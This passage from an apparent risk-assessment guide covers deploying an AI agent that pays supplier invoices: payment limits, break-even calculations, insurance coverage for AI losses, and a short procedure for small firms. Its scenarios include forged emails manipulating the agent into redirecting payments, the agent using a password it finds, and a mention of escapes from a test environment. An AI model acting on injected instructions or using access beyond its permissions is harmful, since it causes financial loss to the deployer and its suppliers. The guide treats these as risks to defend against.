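| Reopen if | The supplier changes the model; the agent gains a tool or permission; anyone automates transfers into the account; volume passes 600 invoices a day; a limit test fails; a wrong payment exceeds £20,000, even if the company recovers it |
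| Agreed by | The five assessors and the finance director |

The assessment led to six decisions:

1. The bank's £500,000 daily limit is now on, and the treasurer will test it every quarter.
2. The payment account starts each day with £500,000. The remaining money is in a reserve account with a different password, and the treasurer transfers more only after someone has signed off the previous evening's check.
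3. The agent can no longer edit bank details. One employee telephones the supplier on the number in its contract, and another approves the change. If the supplier doesn't answer, the company doesn't pay.
4. The agent pauses when no finance staff are on duty.
5. The agent can read only the invoice folder, and only the past 12 months of it.
6. A clerk checks each week for overdue invoices from the 40 small suppliers.

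These changes take about £3,000 of staff time a year. The expected loss, calculated as before, is now between £3,300 and £16,000 a year. The saving is therefore at least £7,500 (£23,500 minus £16,000), so the changes are worth making wherever the true figures lie within the two ranges. The manager's original answer, one wrong payment of £20,000, would have justified little beyond the telephone check.

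Writing down the exclusions also lets later readers challenge them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a whole safety assessment can become invalid when its assumptions about a system or its safeguards fail, and that assessors often leave those assumptions undocumented. Here, someone who joins the company next year can see that its assessment of the agent depends on internal audit to catch collusion, and can ask whether internal audit does catch it.

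The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends reviewing a risk when circumstances require it, instead of at fixed intervals. That suits agents, but somebody has to notice when a review is needed, so the company also needs a fixed review date. It uses 31 December, when the period covered by the assessment ends.

### A tail that nobody can price

The team could not put a price on a leak of suppliers' correspondence. A deployer in this position can limit the agent's access, make its actions reversible, insure against the loss, or decide not to deploy the agent.

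Limiting access should usually come first because it works without an estimate of the probability. The company has done this by restricting the agent to 12 months of invoice emails.

A delay can make some actions reversible, though it doesn't help with leaked emails. If the company holds the first payment to any changed bank account until the next working day, the finance team can cancel it after the evening check.

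For losses with a known maximum but an unknown probability, the company can calculate a break-even chance. Suppose the agent saves £60,000 a year. If its only serious risk were losing £3 million, it would be worth running as long as the yearly chance of that loss was below

$$\frac{60{,}000}{3{,}000{,}000} = 2\%.$$

With a maximum loss of £500,000, the break-even chance rises to 12%. People who can't say whether a chance is 1% or 3% may still be confident that it is below 12%.

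That calculation should not decide whether to risk ruin, because a bankrupt company can't collect next year's savings. Under a stricter rule, no single failure should let the agent cause a loss that the company, or anyone it deals with, could not survive. If such a loss would take two failures, the deployer should check that they have no common cause. If cutting the agent's access can't satisfy the rule, a person should carry out the dangerous step instead. If that is impossible, the deployer should not use the agent for the job.

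The invoice agent broke this rule when the team first assessed it, because the missing bank limit alone exposed the wages. It now meets the rule for financial losses, because losing £2.4 million would also require access to the reserve account. The weekly check adds protection for the 40 small suppliers. The risk from the remaining emails is a matter of judgement, and the finance director accepts it in writing.

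### What insurance covered in 2026

For years, ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because nothing in them excluded such losses. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that insurers have started to write explicit terms. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes libel.

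By July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but nobody yet knew how many would adopt them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurer Berkley had already written a much wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors, which removes coverage for claims over almost any use or development of AI. These exclusions would make little difference to the invoice agent's largest loss, because liability policies cover harm to other people, not money stolen from the company.

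Cyber policies are more relevant, but most require a security event such as unauthorised access, and an agent that pays a forged invoice is using access the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most insurers were clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Some were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that works as designed, and for failures of one model that affect many organisations at once. The second exclusion would remove cover in one of the cases where a deployer's own safeguards are most likely to fail together.

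#### Crime policies and forged invoices

Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, but its computer fraud coverage may not apply to a forged invoice. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes an American case in which SJ Computers received fake invoices that appeared to come from a regular supplier but gave a new bank account number. The chief executive called the supplier to check, left a voicemail, and paid before anyone called back.

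The company's policy covered up to $100,000 for social engineering fraud and up to $1 million for computer fraud. The insurer accepted a claim under the smaller limit, and the court rejected one under the larger. The policy defined social engineering fraud as intentionally misleading "an Employee or Authorized Person". If an agent reads the forged email and pays without any employee seeing it, an insurer could argue that no employee was misled. The computer fraud cover might not apply either, because it excluded losses from payments based on fraudulent instructions. The court did not have to consider a case in which software acted on a forged email.

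Wells, of the insurance broker WTW, reports in *AI‑driven fraud and corporate crime* (2026) that crime insurers say the use of AI will not affect an otherwise valid claim. Wells still recommends checking policies for the phrase "natural person", especially where AI takes over work that employees used to do. *What to Know About Cyber-Enabled Fraud and How Insurance Can Help* (Insurance Journal, 2026) adds that some policies provide cover only if employees confirm changed bank details by a separate call or email. The company's new telephone rule might therefore protect its insurance as well as its money. The company should ask the insurer in writing whether a check by the agent would meet this condition.

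#### Policies written for agents

In November 2026 the insurer Cowbell announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. One of its example claims involves an agent very similar to the invoice agent. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes how the agent misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments and payments for cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the company can't recover all its money.

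The policy is available from January 2027. It applies when, among other events, an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval or is manipulated, so it can apply without a conventional hack. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists unrecovered funds and usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop among the losses the policy may cover. No claims record yet shows how Cowbell will apply these terms.

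Cowbell's underwriters consider how well a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls apply to them. Zhu (2026) argues in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that insurers should base prices on the authority a company gives an agent, since the same model is much riskier in a payment system than as a drafting aid. A company that restricts its agent reduces its access bound, and could also pay a lower premium if insurers set prices this way.

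#### What remains after the insurer pays

A policy that covers an agent may still pay only part of a large loss. It may contain a sub-limit, which is a lower ceiling for one type of loss. Life Insurance International, citing the Financial Times, reports that QBE and Beazley drafted sub-limits that would cap payouts for certain AI losses at roughly 10% of a policy's value. These would apply to specific risks, such as criminals running up a company's AI usage charges, but brokers feared that insurers might extend them to others. Beazley said its wording was not yet in any active policy, and QBE said it was not narrowing its core cover.

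Suppose the invoice company had a £2 million insurance policy with a 10% sub-limit that applied to its agent. The insurer would pay at most £200,000, so the company would bear £300,000 of a £500,000 loss, or £2.8 million of a £3 million one. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss but leaves the company exposed to the tail, so insurance is a poor substitute for a payment limit, though it can make a bounded loss easier to absorb.

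Insurers also find the largest losses hard to cover. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, names very large possible losses, large average losses and unequal information as the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. In its survey, heavy users of generative AI and firms that had already had serious incidents seemed keener than others to buy cover, which worries insurers because it leaves them with riskier customers than average. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated inspection system that passes an entire production run, turning one faulty item into thousands of identical claims.

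Cover may still be possible when data is scarce. Zhu points out that cyber insurance developed with the help of scenarios and stress tests, before insurers had a long record of claims. A deployer can also reduce an insurer's uncertainty by showing it the access bound and the results of the limit tests.

Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* suggests reviewing every policy with a broker and asking which would pay first on "our worst AI day." That's a good exercise, but a company that tries only one bad day truncates the tail again. The invoice company can repeat the exercise for all five of its scenarios.

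| Scenario | Policy to check first | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Forged email redirects payments | Crime | Does deceiving an agent count as deceiving an employee? |
| Misread format underpays 300 suppliers | AI liability | Does it cover the cost of correcting the accounts? |
| Thief removes the bank's limit | Crime and cyber | Which pays first, and how much? |
| A week without the model | Cyber | Does it cover an outage at a supplier? |
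| Agent uses a password it finds | Cyber | Is that unauthorised access if the agent was allowed to read the email? |

After an incident, the answers may depend on details found only in the company's logs. Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) advises policyholders to keep records of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of human approvals.

### The cost for a small deployer

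The full procedure might take each of the five people three hours, or 15 hours in all. That is reasonable for an agent with access to £3 million, but too much for a florist with two staff whose agent refunds unhappy customers. A small deployer can do a shorter version in an hour:

1. Spend 10 minutes listing what the agent can reach and whom it could harm in a year.
2. Spend 10 minutes working out the most it could do before someone notices, first with the safeguards working and then without them.
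3. Spend 10 minutes having two people write down, separately, the chance of exceeding two loss levels, then comparing answers.
4. Spend 15 minutes on one likely incident and one that seems unrealistic.
5. Spend 10 minutes asking what loss would close the business, and what could defeat two safeguards together.
6. Spend 5 minutes writing down what was left out and what would reopen the assessment.

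Suppose the florist's agent can make 100 refunds a day of up to £50 each, and the shop is closed on Sunday and Monday. The agent could refund £10,000 before anyone looked on Tuesday morning. If the business could not survive losing £8,000, the owner should set a daily limit of £500 with the payment provider, which would cut the possible loss over those two days to £1,000. The owner can work this out without estimating probabilities, so a deployer with even less time should do the second step and compare the result with what the business can afford to lose.

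Two people who work together every day will probably overlook the same things, so a friend who runs another shop could be a useful third participant. The Royal Academy of Engineering notes that scenario techniques often rely on workshops that many organisations could run, while some ways of tracing links between risks need specialist modelling.

### False precision

The company's 1% chance of losing over £2 million is the average of five guesses, but someone who sees "1%" in a record may take it for a measurement. The record should therefore keep the individual answers, which in the first round ran from 0% to 2%. It could also use wide bands, which Wisakanto and colleagues compare to probability bounds analysis, an established method that works with ranges instead of single values.

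Rough numbers were enough for this decision. If the group had overestimated every probability by a factor of two, the smallest saving from the company's changes would fall from £7,500 to £3,750 a year, still more than the £3,000 the changes cost. If the group had overestimated by a factor of three, the smallest saving would be £2,500, and the company would need better estimates to justify the changes on cost alone.

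This criticism applies just as much to the single question, because "one wrong payment of £20,000" looks exact but depends on a cut-off the manager hasn't stated.

### Paralysis by remote possibilities

People can always imagine a worse disaster. A team that had to prepare for every disaster it could imagine would never deploy an agent, and so might reject one that was safer than the clerk it would have replaced.

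The access bound helps here because every scenario must start from a permission the agent has or a safeguard that could fail. If somebody suggests that the invoice agent might shut down the local power grid, the team can ask which permission would let it do so. If nobody can name one, the team records the idea as excluded. This rule could wrongly exclude a route nobody understands yet, as the escapes from OpenAI's test environment showed. It therefore works better for an agent with a few narrow tools than for one with general use of a computer.

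Including a possibility in the record doesn't oblige the company to spend money on it. The team can act on a scenario, insure against it, accept it or exclude it, and can record any of these decisions in one line. If the model is unavailable for a week, the company will accept up to 2,000 late payments and ask a clerk to pay the 40 small suppliers by hand. It decides against keeping a second AI system on standby.

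### Gaming by people who want approval

The manager wants the agent approved and could manipulate the procedure without telling an outright lie. The easiest way is to choose a small exposure, such as one invoice. The manager could also invite agreeable colleagues, count controls that nobody has tested, or split one agent into five so that each has a small access bound.

The person running the procedure can prevent much of this by fixing the exposure and loss levels for every agent in the company, choosing the participants, and accepting a control only after a test. If several agents share an account, a password or a model, the assessment should cover them together. The access bound is the hardest answer to manipulate because a colleague can recalculate it.

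The private estimates are easier to bias, but a company with many agents can check some of them later. Suppose it has 20 agents, and the groups assessing them estimate that each agent has a 5% chance per year of causing a loss over £20,000. If the agents are independent, the company should expect one such loss a year, and the chance of three or more is about 7.5%. Three in the first year would suggest that the estimates were too low or that the agents are failing together. The company can't check estimates for losses over £2 million this way, because 20 agents would produce too few losses of that size.

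Bias can also make estimates too high. A security engineer who wants a bigger budget has a motive to exaggerate, and so does a clerk who fears losing a job to the agent. The group should ask for the reasons behind high estimates as well as low ones. In this example, the security engineer gave a good reason, and the treasurer could test it the same week.

### When one scenario is enough

One scenario is enough if the access bound is small even when the safeguards fail. For example, an agent that books meeting rooms from a list, and can't send messages or read private calendars, might at worst double-book every room for a week. Its deployer can record that scenario and stop there, unless the agent is one of thousands of copies that could all fail at once.

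The deployer can also stop estimating when every serious scenario leads to the same decision. If a company plans to remove an agent's payment rights because of the forged email scenario, it doesn't need to estimate the chance of a software fault in the same payment tool.

A single scenario can also be the right choice for rehearsing an emergency. The invoice company might tell its staff that the agent has just sent £300,000 to an unknown account, then time how long they take to stop the agent and reach the bank. The next rehearsal should use a different scenario, perhaps one set in the week after Christmas.
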